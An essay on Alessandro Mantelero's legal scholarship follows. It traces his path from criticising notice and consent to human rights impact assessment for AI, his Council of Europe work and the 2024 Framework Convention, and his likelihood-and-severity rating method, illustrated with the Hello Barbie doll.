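# Alessandro Mantelero on human rights impact assessment for AI

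## From consent to impact assessment, 2012–2018

Alessandro Mantelero is a legal scholar who works on data protection and the regulation of artificial intelligence. He argues that anyone who builds or uses an AI system should assess, before and during use, how it may affect each relevant human right. He is an associate professor in the department of management and production engineering at Politecnico di Torino, the technical university of Turin, where he teaches private law to engineering students. From 2022 to 2025 he also held a Jean Monnet Chair, an EU-funded academic post, in Mediterranean Digital Societies and Law. According to Politecnico di Torino's flyer *Jean Monnet Chair in Mediterranean Digital Societies and Law* (2025), the chair was meant to promote the study of computer law around the Mediterranean and give the region's countries more of a voice in EU debates on regulation.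 He was a scientific expert for the Council of Europe from 2016 to 2022 and has advised the Brazilian Senate on AI legislation, according to the OECD's profile page *Alessandro Mantelero*. He also advises INTERPOL and the United Nations Development Programme, according to his biography at Politecnico di Torino.

Much of Mantelero's work concerns the relation between the data protection impact assessment (DPIA) and the human rights impact assessment (HRIA). The DPIA comes from Article 35 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. An organisation that plans a high-risk use of personal data must first describe the processing, judge whether it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to people's rights and freedoms, and set out how it will address them. If the risk remains high, it must consult the national data protection authority before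 starting. The HRIA developed separately, mainly around business projects such as mines. Assessors identify whose rights a project may harm, rate the harm, and propose ways to prevent or repair it. An HRIA therefore starts from people and whatever rights they hold, rather than from the data as a DPIA does. Mantelero's focus shifted from data to people between 2012 and 2018, beginning with his criticism of consent.

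### The case against notice and consent

In *Beyond Data*, the book that brings this work together, Mantelero (2022) dates its start to an article he published in an Italian law review in 2012. He worried then that a few large players were accumulating both data and the power to predict from it. He developed the argument during two spring terms at the Oxford Internet Institute and set it out in full in *The future of consumer data protection in the E.U.* (Mantelero, 2014). The paper criticizes "notice and consent", under which a company tells people what it will do with their data and they agree.

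Mantelero begins with the history of data protection, in which consent came late. The first European laws responded to the mainframe computers of the 1960s, which let governments and large corporations combine records from scattered paper archives. Those laws required database owners to notify or register their databases, gave citizens a right of access, and set up supervisory authorities. They did not provide for individual consent, because the state collected most of the data and made collection compulsory, and ordinary people could not have understood the machines. Consent was introduced with the personal computer and computerised direct marketing, when customer profiles became commercially valuable and people wanted a say in the trade. In his account, consent worked tolerably at the time because the analysis was simple enough for consumers to see roughly why a shop wanted their data.

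He argues that predictive analytics undoes that condition. Consent requires a stated purpose, but companies run these analyses to find correlations that nobody predicted, so they cannot list the later uses when they collect the data. A vague notice gives people little information, and few will follow a long, detailed one, so in either case they agree to something they have not understood.

Understanding what they consent to would not help users much if they had no alternative service. Mantelero describes two kinds of lock-in. Users stay on a social network because their friends are there and they cannot rebuild the same set of contacts elsewhere. Incompatible data formats also keep users in place by making it hard to move their data to a rival service.

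Mantelero does not expect cheaper hardware and more widespread skills to break the power of the "data barons" (big companies, government agencies and the intermediaries between them) the way cheap computers broke the mainframe owners' monopoly in the 1970s and 1980s. The data barons' advantage lies in databases that they build up as a by-product of their market position, and outsiders cannot buy that position. He also rejects anonymisation as a solution. Analysts can often work back from anonymous data to a name, and even where they cannot, a company can still learn how a group behaves and treat its members worse for it.

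His replacement borrows from the rules for medicines, where a regulator judges the risks before the product reaches anyone. It applies to big data analytics and to markets where users are locked in, and elsewhere he would keep consent. It works like this:

- The company has outside assessors examine the planned processing. They look at data protection and also at social surveillance, discrimination and the ethics of the use. The data protection authority sets the assessors' professional requirements.
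- The authority reviews the result, hears interested parties if need be, asks for changes and approves or refuses.
- After approval the company may enrol all its users without asking them first. It must send them a notice with the results of the assessment and let them opt out.
- New features require a fresh assessment, and significant changes a fresh authorisation.

Companies would pay a fee with each application, so that the authority has its own funding. They would publish a short version of the assessment without trade secrets.

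Mantelero argues that users would not lose bargaining power over their data under his scheme, because they never had any. The offer is nearly always take it or leave it. That seems right about consent as companies practise it. But a person who does not read a consent notice will not read an opt-out notice either, so nearly all the protection in his scheme comes from the authority. He acknowledges that the system works only if authorities are politically and financially independent of governments and companies. His evidence that they can do the job is a few cases, including a joint letter from European authorities to Google about its Glass headset and an Irish audit of Facebook. Authorities in these cases spotted risks that users had missed, but vetting every analytics project in Europe in advance is a much larger task.

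It is also difficult to decide when the duty to carry out an assessment should begin. The European Parliament's draft of the GDPR would have required one once a company processed the data of more than 5,000 people in a year. Mantelero objected that analytics can do serious harm to a small group, and he wanted the duty to apply to any use of big data analytics. He conceded in the same passage that it is hard to distinguish a big data archive from an ordinary database, which is a problem for his own proposal too. In the GDPR, the legislators instead kept consent as one of the legal grounds for processing, had the organisation carry out its own DPIA, and required it to consult the authority only if high risk remains.

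### Private data in the hands of the state

Governments are among the data barons because only they and big companies can afford large-scale analytics. Mantelero and the Italian lawyer Giuseppe Vaciago make this point in *The "Dark Side" of Big Data* (2013), and add that government agencies increasingly ask companies for the data they hold. Mantelero's 2014 article describes two stages in this process. A service provider first collects personal data under its privacy policy, with the user's consent and for a stated purpose. The state then obtains the data through a compulsory order or the company's voluntary cooperation. As a result, people supply the state with information that they would probably have refused to give an official who asked for it.

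This adds to the case against consent, because users agree to a deal with the company without learning anything about the second stage. The pair wanted specific rules on the flow of information from companies to the state. Mantelero and Vaciago (2015), in *Data protection in a big data society*, extended the point to criminal investigation and asked what happens to "reasonable suspicion", the requirement that police have grounds to suspect a particular person, when software makes the predictions. By then, US police forces had put people on lists of potential offenders because of remote connections to those who had committed serious crimes. Such a list sorts people into a category, and rights of access or consent over their own files don't fully address that.

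### Groups whose members do not know they belong

Privacy law had little to offer here because it gives rights to individuals. Mantelero (2016) acknowledges in *Personal data for decisional purposes in the age of analytics* that courts and policymakers had considered the social side of privacy, but the right still belonged to the individual whose data was used. He proposed a separate layer of protection for groups and developed it in a chapter of Taylor, Floridi and van der Sloot's *Group Privacy* (2017).

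The term "group privacy" already had two meanings. For the legal scholar Edward Bloustein, it was the privacy that individuals enjoy when they confide in one another, as spouses do, or a penitent and a priest. For Alan Westin, it was the privacy of an organisation's internal affairs. Both theories assume that members know they belong to the group. In big data analysis, the analyst creates the group by selecting a cluster of people who share some attribute. These people have usually never met and do not know the group exists.

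Mantelero's best example is a credit score for a small geographic area. A scoring company combines hundreds of factors from dozens of sources to rate a neighbourhood, and the rating applies to everyone who lives there, whatever their own financial record. The residents share an interest in not being branded as likely defaulters, even if they don't object to the use of their own data and the file contains no errors to correct. Mantelero's chapter therefore defines collective privacy as a right to limit harm to the group from invasive or discriminatory data processing. This definition has little to do with secrecy, which was central to older theories of privacy.

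He calls such interests "non-aggregative", a notion he takes from the legal theorist Dwight Newman, meaning that they do not depend on adding up what each member wants. Some residents may like the scoring because it brings them better offers. The collective interest exists despite their disagreement because it rests on values that the society treats as fundamental, such as equality. This approach depends heavily on someone's judgement of what those values are, and Mantelero admits that the answer varies with time and place, as American attitudes to surveillance did before and after September 2001. For a common baseline he turns to the international charters of fundamental rights. He gave this idea only a few sentences in a 2017 chapter about privacy, but they already outline the later method.

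Mantelero would have associations represent the residents, with a place in the risk assessment and the power to sue, and would put the data protection authority in charge of the whole process. He prefers that authority to equality or consumer bodies because each of those deals with one kind of harm, while data processing is common to all of them. Consumer law is a closer model for this than trade unions, because there too a common harm falls on strangers, and associations act for them alongside a public authority. Trade unions represent employees in decisions about surveillance at work and can see patterns that a single worker cannot, but employees share an employer and know each other. The people in a cluster share only what the analyst has picked out, and the next run of the software may move them to a different cluster, so they cannot elect representatives.

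This leaves open which associations qualify. He says that the law would need criteria, and that often only the assessment reveals whose interests are at stake. The assessors would therefore have to begin before they knew whom to invite, though a preliminary round could probably deal with that. Data-Pop Alliance, a research coalition on data and development, raises the harder objection that a group right protects only a group with the legal personality to enforce it in court, while big data extracts its value from passive groups that have neither that capacity nor any awareness of themselves. This objection is stronger against a group right alone than against Mantelero's proposal, which relies on assessment in advance precisely because such groups cannot be expected to sue. But it does suggest that the procedure in his theory would protect people and the "right" would add rather little. Helm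 (2016), in *Group Privacy in Times of Big Data*, discusses Mantelero's collective dimension as one of three approaches to the problem, alongside Linnet Taylor's work on the tracking of people's movements and Albert Ingold's on group rights.

### From PESIA to HRESIA

Mantelero got the chance to build the procedure in Virt-EU, a research project on ethics and innovation that the EU funded from 2017 to 2019. He was the scientific lead for the Turin team, and the partners included the IT University of Copenhagen and the London School of Economics. The project produced the Privacy, Ethical and Social Impact Assessment (PESIA), which added questions about a technology's effect on society to the existing privacy assessment. The project's *PESIA first report* reviews the GDPR's DPIA procedure and its limits, including its focus on the individual at the expense of the collective. The Council of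 Europe's 2017 big data guidelines, on which Mantelero advised, also call for an assessment of legal, social and ethical impact.

Mantelero himself points out a weakness in PESIA: its legal part remained largely about data protection. In effect, the model treated rights such as freedom of expression and freedom from discrimination as ethical or social concerns, even though treaties and courts protect them. In 2018 he presented it in Geneva at a privacy workshop organised by the UN human rights office. Joe Cannataci, then the UN's special rapporteur on privacy, urged him to look past data protection to human rights as a whole. Discussions at a meeting of the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights a few days later also encouraged this broader approach. These exchanges led to the blueprint for the Human Rights, Ethical and Social Impact Assessment (HRESIA).

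Cannataci later described the layers of the assessment in his foreword to *Beyond Data*. The assessors first identify the human rights relevant to the technology, which provide a universal standard. They then add a local standard by defining the ethical and social values that matter in the place where people will use it. Finally, they apply both to the particular system. For the area credit score, the assessors would examine non-discrimination as well as privacy, then ask whether this community finds it acceptable to judge people by their neighbours. They would also look at how this lender's system uses the score, since using it to steer advertising is different from using it to decide mortgages.

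The human rights impact assessment (HRIA) is the central component. For the ethical and social part, the book replaces the questionnaire with a committee of experts, modelled on those that review medical research. The people affected take part in the process, and the assessment is repeated as the product develops. Cannataci grants that a book of this length cannot prove the method useful for every kind of AI, but he calls it a better start than most. He also suggested the change of direction, so his praise carries less weight than a stranger's.

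### Would a proper DPIA be enough?

The DPIA covers more than privacy, since Article 35 of the GDPR refers to risks to "the rights and freedoms of natural persons". A lawyer could reasonably ask why a new instrument is needed if a properly conducted DPIA already addresses those risks. This reading has good support, some of it in Mantelero's own footnotes. In 2014 the Article 29 Working Party, then the joint body of Europe's data protection authorities, said that the risk-based approach should consider every potential adverse effect, up to and including a general loss of social trust. By the time Mantelero wrote *Beyond Data*, others were calling for the DPIA to be reshaped into a human rights assessment.

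Mantelero's first answer is based on practice. He writes that the assessment models the authorities offer under the GDPR "do nothing to pay greater attention to the societal consequences" than the old privacy assessments did. If so, an organisation can complete the official template without thinking seriously about free expression or discrimination. He and the legal scholar Maria Samantha Esposito had already published a review of the authorities' own decisions in 2021. Taken alone, though, this criticism of the models is an argument for better templates, which nothing in Article 35 stops an authority from writing.

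His other reason would apply even with a better template. He argues that to make the DPIA cover everything, its advocates have to stretch data protection, for instance by reading its fairness principle so broadly that it covers every possible wrong. He wants the assessor to consider each right separately rather than as an aspect of data protection. A lawyer who treats a biased hiring tool as a data protection problem will ask whether the data were accurate and the processing transparent. Both may be true even if the tool rejects women more often than equally qualified men.

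A further gap follows from his 2014 argument about anonymous data. The GDPR governs personal data, so a company that works only with properly anonymised records has no duty to carry out a DPIA, however badly the resulting policy treats a neighbourhood or an age group. Improving how organisations carry out DPIAs cannot close this gap. The objection still has much of its force for the many systems that do process personal data, because a broad and conscientious DPIA could do most of what HRESIA asks, provided the people who carry it out know more than data protection law.

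## Council of Europe work and the case for human rights over ethics, 2016–2022

Mantelero worked out many of these ideas while advising the Council of Europe, a Strasbourg organisation separate from the European Union. It was founded in 1949 and has 46 member states, including non-EU countries such as the United Kingdom, Turkey and Ukraine. Its members negotiate treaties on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and each treaty binds only the states that ratify it. The best known is the European Convention on Human Rights, which the European Court of Human Rights enforces. Convention 108, a data protection treaty from 1981, is open to countries outside Europe.

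The Belgian legal philosopher Antoinette Rouvroy was writing a report on big data for the committee that oversees Convention 108. Mantelero recalls in the preface to *Beyond Data* that he read her draft online and posted several comments, which led to him becoming an adviser to the committee.

### The guidelines of 2017 and 2019

The committee adopted guidelines on big data in January 2017. Mantelero explains their "architecture of values" in a report included in the Council of Europe's *Artificial Intelligence and Data Protection* (2019). An organisation planning a large-scale analysis of personal data begins with the international human rights charters, then considers the values and interests of the community concerned. If the project could have a high impact on ethical values, the organisation can set up an ethics committee to identify which values are at stake in that particular use of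 data.

Under the same guidelines, organisations should test their analysis for bias on a small amount of data before using it at scale. The people who take decisions should also be free to reject the software's recommendation. Mantelero doubts that putting a person in charge is enough to guarantee this freedom, because the software looks objective, its workings are hard to follow, and an employee who overrules it may be penalised.

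He wrote the 2019 report as the committee's rapporteur on AI and data protection. The committee adopted a second set of guidelines on 25 January 2019, and the Council of Europe's catalogue entry for *Artificial intelligence and data protection* names his report as their basis. Under these guidelines, developers, manufacturers and service providers should:

- assess the possible harm to human rights, and take precautions against it from the design stage;
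- check the quality, origin and amount of the personal data they use, and cut what they don't need;
- consult independent committees of experts, and involve the people whom the system may affect;
- tell people when they are interacting with an AI application, explain the reasoning behind its results, and offer a feasible alternative to it;
- watch for harm throughout the system's life, which the guidelines call "algorithm vigilance".

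They should also be careful about moving a model from one setting to another. Mantelero's report gives the example of PredPol, a policing tool that used an earthquake-prediction algorithm to identify crime hotspots.

Governments should give supervisory authorities enough resources to monitor this, protect the independence of the expert committees, and involve the public in debate about AI's role. When public bodies buy AI systems, they should require suppliers to be transparent, assess the effects on human rights beforehand and monitor them afterwards. Neither set of guidelines is binding, so a company that ignores them breaks the law only if a statute or ratified treaty imposes the same duty. Procurement partly addresses this, since a supplier must meet any duty that a public body writes into its contract.

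In the report, Mantelero also responds to the argument that biased software is tolerable because people are biased too. He says that a flaw in a system affects everyone in similar circumstances, while a human error affects one case. This understates human bias, since a prejudiced official also repeats the same mistake. His better point is that comparing total harm hides who suffers it. Self-driving cars could kill fewer people overall and still kill more pedestrians. He adds that society excuses human errors more readily, and that AI made more mistakes than people in most complicated decisions. That last claim depended on the systems of 2018, but the point about distribution applies however accurate the software becomes.

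### Four faults of ethics guidelines

By this time companies, governments and research bodies had published dozens of ethics guidelines for AI. Mantelero thinks regulation should start from human rights instead. He accepts that these rights have ethical roots, but legislators and courts have given them a definite form, with duties that people can enforce. In *Beyond Data*, he sets out four problems with starting from ethics.

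Ethics guidelines create uncertainty about what the law requires. They typically list privacy, safety, non-discrimination and accountability as principles, although these are already legal duties in many fields. A manufacturer that reads about product safety in an ethics charter may think it is only good practice and overlook its legal liability. Companies also gain more room to regulate themselves, because they can adapt a code of ethics to their own interests.

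Another fault is heterogeneity, since philosophers disagree about what makes an action right. Suppose a hospital's software saves the most lives by giving patients with poor prospects a low priority for intensive care. A developer who judges by consequences may approve of it, while one who believes in an equal duty to each patient may refuse to build it. Many guidelines do not say which theory they follow. Ethical values also vary with context, both between societies and between groups within a society.

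The fourth fault is the "transplant" of values from one field to another. Mantelero's example is the American institutional review board, a committee that approves research on human subjects. Regulators designed its rules for medicine after the Nazi experiments and later scandals, then extended them to social science without paying enough attention to the differences. A medical experiment starts from a hypothesis and a detailed protocol, it can injure participants, and doctors must do no harm. Data analysis may have no fixed hypothesis, and some of it legitimately causes harm, as when it helps convict a criminal. Applying "do no harm" to AI without further thought would mean condemning that use.

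Mantelero checks this worry against a 2019 survey of 84 AI policy documents by Anna Jobin and colleagues. Transparency appeared in 73 of them, responsibility in 60, privacy in 47, and freedom and autonomy in 34. All four already exist in law. Among the common values, only non-maleficence (60 documents) and beneficence (41) came from ethics, and medical ethics is the obvious source. He concludes that the risk of a transplant is limited. His own evidence weakens the case for the fourth fault and strengthens the case for the first, because it suggests that most of these documents restate existing law as ethics.

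In its 2017 guidelines, the Council also looked for "common guiding ethical values" in the human rights charters, and Mantelero endorsed this in his 2019 report. By 2022 he was criticising others for an "improper overlap" between ethics and law. He had evidently changed his mind about how to describe the relation between the two, though he had always wanted rights to be the basis of the assessment.

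### Are human rights any clearer?

Much of the same criticism applies to human rights. "Private life" is a broad term, and states disagree about how far the right extends. Mantelero concedes that national laws apply human rights differently, so there is still some variation and dependence on context. He answers that written charters, regional courts and a shared legal doctrine limit these differences.

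This argument is convincing where courts have ruled. A lender learns very little from an ethics charter's instruction to "be fair", but its lawyers can look up which grounds of discrimination the law prohibits and which justifications judges have accepted. The argument is weaker for a new practice that no court has considered. Human rights bodies also contradict each other. In 2014 the European Court of Human Rights upheld France's ban on covering the face in public, but in 2018 the UN Human Rights Committee found that the ban had violated the rights of two women convicted for wearing the niqab.

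Rights can also conflict and then have to be weighed against each other. Some writers argue that this balancing depends on ethical values, so human rights are incomplete without ethics. Mantelero calls this view "ethics after" and considers it only partly correct, because case law has already settled much of how to balance rights. For conflicts that courts have not yet considered, those writers have the stronger argument.

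He put his own position more strongly in 2020, when he wrote that only human rights could provide a universal reference for regulating AI. The book describes them as clearer, better defined and more stable than ethical values. This more modest claim seems right, especially in Europe, where a person can take a dispute about rights to court and get a binding judgment.

### From existing treaties to rules for AI

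In September 2019 the Council of Europe set up the Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI) to examine whether a legal framework for AI was feasible and what it might contain. Mantelero (2020), in *Analysis of the International legally binding instruments*, gave the committee a method for deriving the rules from treaties that already existed. *Beyond Data* calls it the "principles-based approach". In the 2020 paper it has three steps:

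1. Mapping: find the binding treaties in a field and extract their main principles.
2. Contextualisation: restate each principle for the problems that AI creates, using non-binding guidelines for the detail.
3. Harmonisation: compare the fields and draw up a list of the principles they share.

Mantelero starts from treaties rather than from rights in the abstract because each treaty already defines what the rights mean in its own field. The paper covers data protection, health, democracy and justice. For a first overview, he surveyed the Council's own departments in February 2020 and counted how often they named each principle. Non-discrimination came up 15 times, privacy and data protection 11, transparency 9 and accountability 3. He warns that the ranking is more meaningful than the exact counts, because the survey used open questions and the categories overlap.

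Transparency is an example of how the method works. Convention 108+, the 2018 update of the data protection treaty, requires organisations to inform people about the use of their data. It also gives people a right to learn, on request, the reasoning behind processing whose results apply to them. To restate these rules for AI, Mantelero has to consider where they fail. A notice can go out of date because developers keep changing the software. Trade secrets may prevent a company from publishing its code, and few people could read the code if it were published. With some kinds of machine learning, nobody can fully explain a result.

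His restated principle of transparency gives people a right to know when they are interacting directly with an AI system, and to receive simple information about its purpose and effects, including any automated decisions. They can also ask for the reasoning behind a decision that applies to them. The information must be good enough for them to challenge the outcome, and states should promote research on AI that people can explain and audit. Finally, he compares fields and includes transparency among the shared principles because medical law gives patients a right to information about their health.

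The Oviedo Convention, the Council's 1997 treaty on biomedicine, lets doctors treat people who cannot consent only for their direct benefit, with narrow exceptions. In *Beyond Data*, Mantelero draws on this to argue that the patient's best interest should be the main criterion when an AI-based treatment is too opaque for consent to be a sufficient basis. This restatement is a new rule and needs its own defence, because the treaty's rule is for people who lack the capacity to decide, such as small children. An adult faced with an opaque system has that capacity but lacks information, and might prefer a treatment that a doctor can explain.

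### What remains for ethics committees

Mantelero leaves two questions to ethical and social review. The first is acceptability, since a community may not want a predictive policing system even if it is lawful and has safeguards. The second, which he calls the "substitution rate", is whether there is a feasible alternative. For example, a city considering AI cameras against crime should ask whether the money would do more good in social programmes. Both questions arise only after assessors have found the system compatible with human rights, so public approval cannot excuse a violation.

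Mantelero assigns questions about a community's values to expert committees because a questionnaire has no benchmark for them. The law provides one for rights, but someone has to find out what a particular community values. He borrows the committees' procedures from medicine and research but not the values of those fields, which he warns against transplanting to AI.

Hospital ethics committees are often voluntary, and doctors may use them to pass on responsibility for hard decisions. Mantelero has served on ethics panels of the agency that runs the European Research Council's grants. These panels can approve a project, attach conditions, demand a further review or reject it, and they can order checks during the research. But they see a project only after scientists have selected it for funding, so applicants treat ethics as a final obstacle. Reviewers from the applicant's own field may also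 be too lenient. He therefore wants the committee for an AI project to start work during design and review the system again as it changes.

He learned more about power from company ethics boards. Facebook's Oversight Board can issue binding decisions on individual posts, but it takes the design of the service as given. It decided seven cases in 2020, while the company moderated three million posts a day. Mantelero puts the share at 0.00023%, but this divides those seven cases by one day's posts, so the true share was far smaller. Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, had a board that reviewed products during development and got some of them changed. However, the board could only advise, and 42 organisations complained that it did not include people from heavily policed communities. In June 2022 nine board members resigned after Axon announced plans for a drone armed with a Taser.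 The public could not find out who sat on IBM's board.

The committees Mantelero proposes would bring together social scientists, ethicists and people who know the field, with human rights experts handling the legal part. They would usually be temporary, with members chosen for the case, though a public body that often uses similar systems might keep a permanent one. An adviser on social issues could handle daily questions inside the organisation and refer the hardest to the committee. The adviser would need an independent budget and direct access to top management.

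Mantelero would consider making a committee mandatory where a public body imposes a system on citizens who cannot opt out. For private companies it would be voluntary. He does not settle whether the committee's decisions should be binding, because developers may take less responsibility if someone else decides for them. That is a real risk, but Axon had roughly this kind of voluntary committee with only advisory powers. His own complaint about ethics, that companies can follow it when convenient, could also be made against such a committee.

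The people affected take part mainly through interviews, focus groups, consultations and any lay members of the committee. This follows from Mantelero's earlier work on groups, since often only a first assessment can reveal who is affected. He wants participation to begin before anyone chooses a technology. With electronic voting, for example, citizens would first discuss whether to give up paper ballots, then comment on designs. Organisers should give them neutral information at the start and tell them afterwards what effect their views had.

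Mantelero warns that volunteers tend to be richer and better educated than the population, that online consultations exclude some people, and that interest groups may send representatives who pose as ordinary citizens. A company can also steer a consultation towards the result it wants, which he calls "participation washing". He suggests selecting participants deliberately, paying incentives to people on low incomes, holding few meetings, and putting the independent committee in charge rather than the manufacturer. He doesn't say what should happen if the participants reject the system and the company wants to go ahead.

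### The 2024 Framework Convention

On 17 May 2024, the Council of Europe adopted its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. Article 16 requires each party to have measures for identifying, assessing, preventing and mitigating the risks AI systems pose to all three. The measures must take account of the context and of how severe and probable the harm is, continue throughout the system's life, and include monitoring and documentation. Where appropriate, they should also consider the views of the people affected and require testing before first use. Each party must assess whether it needs to ban or suspend uses that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

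Much of this resembles the 2019 guidelines, but this is weak evidence of Mantelero's influence. He wrote that the criteria CAHAI was considering were largely those of any impact assessment. His advisory role ended in 2022, and a successor committee negotiated the treaty between 2022 and 2024. Article 16 does not require expert committees or say how to rate a risk. The Council left that to separate guidance, an assessment model called HUDERIA.

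The duty to tell people that they are dealing with a machine is easier to trace. It appears in the 2019 guidelines, which drew on Mantelero's report, then in CAHAI's proposals, as he summarises them from the Council of Europe's *Feasibility Study* (2020), and then in Article 15 of the Convention. Others were proposing the same duty at the time, so this sequence doesn't show that the idea was his alone. The Convention also has a chapter of general principles, including dignity, transparency, accountability and equality. In 2022 Mantelero had complained that Europe's lawmakers were abandoning such principles for risk management alone, so the final text is closer to his approach than he expected.

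The EU ratified the Convention on 15 May 2026, and Albania's signature a month later brought the number of signatories to 21 (Council of Europe, 2026). The treaty enters into force only after five parties ratify it, including three Council of Europe members, as the auditing firm BABL AI explains in *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*. The EU is not a member, so its ratification counts only towards the five. At the end of June 2026, the Dutch government's Treaty Database page *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed no date of entry into force for the EU, which suggests that the treaty still lacked the other ratifications it needed. Once in force, it will still leave each party some choice in how it deals with private companies, the developers to whom Mantelero addressed most of his guidance.

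## Rating the impact on each right: the method of 2021 and its rivals

In its guidelines, the Council of Europe told developers to assess possible harm to human rights but gave them no way to tell a serious risk from a slight one. In *An evidence-based methodology for human rights impact assessment (HRIA)*, Mantelero and Esposito (2021) proposed a method for rating these risks, which Mantelero reused with small changes in *Beyond Data*. An assessor rates the likelihood and severity of harm to each right separately, changes the product to reduce the worst risks, and then repeats the rating.

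### Where the list of rights comes from

The method is "evidence-based" in that the pair chose which rights to look for by starting from cases that data protection authorities had handled. Mantelero preferred this approach because the same authorities would deal with many of the disputes over AI. Other researchers had imagined scenarios, such as AI in hiring or credit scoring, and worked out which rights might suffer. Mantelero thought such scenarios depend too much on their author's outlook. Another group had counted the principles in published AI guidelines, but he thought guidelines describe what ought to happen rather than what does.

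Esposito did the review and wrote up its findings, while Mantelero wrote the rest of the paper. The review covers more than 700 decisions and other documents from 1994 to 2020, from the authorities of Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom and the EU bodies in which national authorities work together. Esposito set aside those that repeated the same issues or reasoning, which left 350, of which 100 were Italian and only 20 German. Mantelero and Esposito attribute this imbalance to differences in the authorities' powers, the topics they dealt with and the quality of their search engines.

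Esposito grouped what she found under eight headings:

- human dignity
- freedom from discrimination
- personal identity
- physical and psychological integrity
- self-determination
- freedom of expression, thought and religion
- freedom of assembly
- confidential communications

Authorities had invoked dignity against cameras in changing rooms, for example, and freedom of assembly when someone collected the identities of people at a trade union rally. But they often named a right without analysing it, and decided the case on data protection principles such as proportionality and transparency. Their decisions are therefore better evidence of which rights data use affects than of how badly it affects them.

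Almost none of the cases concerned AI directly. The pair treat the authorities' reasoning about other data-intensive systems as a useful proxy, which is fair for surveillance or profiling. A larger problem is that data protection authorities mostly handle data protection disputes. The rights to a fair trial, education and work have no separate headings, though AI can affect all of them. In *Beyond Data*, Mantelero partly fixes this by widening the benchmark to include the decisions of courts and other independent bodies, including equality bodies.

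### From four judgements to one rating

A traditional HRIA takes eight to twelve months. Assessors of the Bisha mine in Eritrea started in July 2013 and reported in February 2014, with an audit the following year. Mantelero wanted something that a small company could use for a single product. His version has four steps:

1. Planning and scoping. The assessor describes the product, its data and its users, finds the relevant laws and court decisions, checks what safeguards exist, and identifies the people affected and others to consult.
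2. Rating. For each right at risk, the assessor judges how likely and how severe the harm would be.
3. Choosing measures. The developer changes the design, starting with the right that has the worst rating.
4. Rating again. The assessor repeats the exercise on the changed product, and does so again if too much risk remains.

Likelihood combines probability and exposure. Probability runs from improbable to highly likely, and exposure runs from "few or very few" of the people identified as potentially at risk to almost all of them. Severity combines the gravity of the harm, from minor to serious or irreversible, with the effort needed to overcome it. Low effort covers annoyances such as time spent correcting information, and very high effort covers harm that a person may never overcome, such as long-term illness or death.

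The assessor gives each of these four variables a level from low to very high, then looks up the combination. This is the table for likelihood:

| Exposure | Low probability | Medium probability | High probability | Very high probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Medium | 2 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| High | 3 | 5 | 9 | 12 |
| Very high | 4 | 7 | 12 | 15 |

And this is the one for severity:

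| Effort | Low gravity | Medium gravity | High gravity | Very high gravity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Medium | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| High | 3 | 5 | 8 | 10 |
| Very high | 5 | 8 | 10 | 12 |

Each table groups its values into low, medium, high and very high bands. A final table combines the likelihood and severity labels into one rating for that right, on the same four levels.

The numbers only help the assessor find the label. Mantelero and Esposito argue that most of the inputs cannot be measured, so experts have to judge them from case law, legal literature and the facts of the product. Experts can reasonably place a risk within a range, but a precise score would suggest knowledge they don't have. The scale has four levels because an even number leaves no middle option for a hesitant assessor. Mantelero still wants some form of measurement, which he says in *The Fundamental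 Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024) helps developers choose less harmful designs and makes them accountable for managing the risk.

The results go on a radial graph with one axis for each right, so a developer can see which right is most affected. Mantelero allows an average across all the rights and includes one in his worked example, but he calls it imprecise because it treats every right as equally important. An average can also hide a severe harm to one right when the effects on the others are mild.

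A company also cannot offset harm to a right against its expected profits. Mantelero contrasts his approach with a plain comparison of risks and benefits, which puts economic interests on the same level as rights. His method treats a legitimate reason for limiting a right separately, as an "excluding factor". The law may require the harmful feature, or a competing interest may prevail under the balancing test.

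The method also requires assessors to know enough about the technology to foresee its consequences. Where they don't, Mantelero would apply the precautionary principle and ban or restrict the use. His example is facial recognition. Research could continue in the meantime, and an assessment would become possible once people understood the risks better.

### A talking doll, rated twice

Mantelero's full worked example is Hello Barbie, an internet-connected doll that Mattel launched in 2015 and later withdrew. A child pressed the belt buckle and spoke, and software chose a reply from more than 8,000 pre-written lines. Mattel's partner ToyTalk stored the recordings, and parents could listen to them, share them or delete them. Mantelero imagines how the makers could have used his method during design, and finds three areas of risk.

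Privacy and data protection receive the worst rating. Mantelero rates the probability of harm as high because the doll records long, largely unsupervised conversations, and exposure as very high because this applies to every user. Together, these give a likelihood of 12, or very high, in the likelihood table. Gravity is high because young children may reveal sensitive information, and effort is medium because parents can delete recordings and talk to the child. These give a severity of 5, or medium, and the overall rating is high.

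Freedom of thought is at risk because some of the 8,000 lines express values, such as "It's so cool that you want to be a mom someday", and no parent will read them all. Mantelero rates probability and exposure as medium, because few lines express values and many cultures accept the values expressed. He rates gravity and effort as low. The result is medium likelihood, low severity and a medium overall rating.

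The last area is psychological and physical safety. A hacker could speak to a child through the doll. Hacking it is easy but offers attackers little profit, so probability is medium. Exposure is low because children mostly play with the doll at home or at school, where adults are nearby. Medium probability and low exposure give a low likelihood. Gravity and effort are both medium, so severity is medium, and the overall rating is medium.

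He then proposes measures. For privacy, the makers would leave out lines that invite personal disclosures, keep the speech functions off until a parent turns them on, store less, encrypt the data and stop using staff to review conversations. For freedom of thought, a diverse team would write the lines, and parents would get a map of the content and the power to change some of it. For safety, he suggests stronger authentication and encryption, and no connection to other smart devices. These are the ratings before and after:

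| Right | Likelihood | Severity | Rating | Likelihood after measures | Severity after measures | Rating after measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy and data protection | Very high | Medium | High | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Freedom of thought | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Psychological and physical safety | Low | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |

The book's summary table lists the likelihood of harm to privacy after the measures as "medium", but the likelihood derived in the text is low. The impact rating is medium with either value.

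Improvements within a band do not show up in the final ratings. The value for the likelihood of harm to safety falls from 2 to 1, and the severity of harm to privacy falls from 5 to 3, but neither label changes. Mantelero acknowledges that the case also understates how effective the measures might be, because the real doll already had several of them, including the button and the pre-written lines. He adds that the assessment would be completely different for a doll that composed its own answers from web searches, which would be far riskier.

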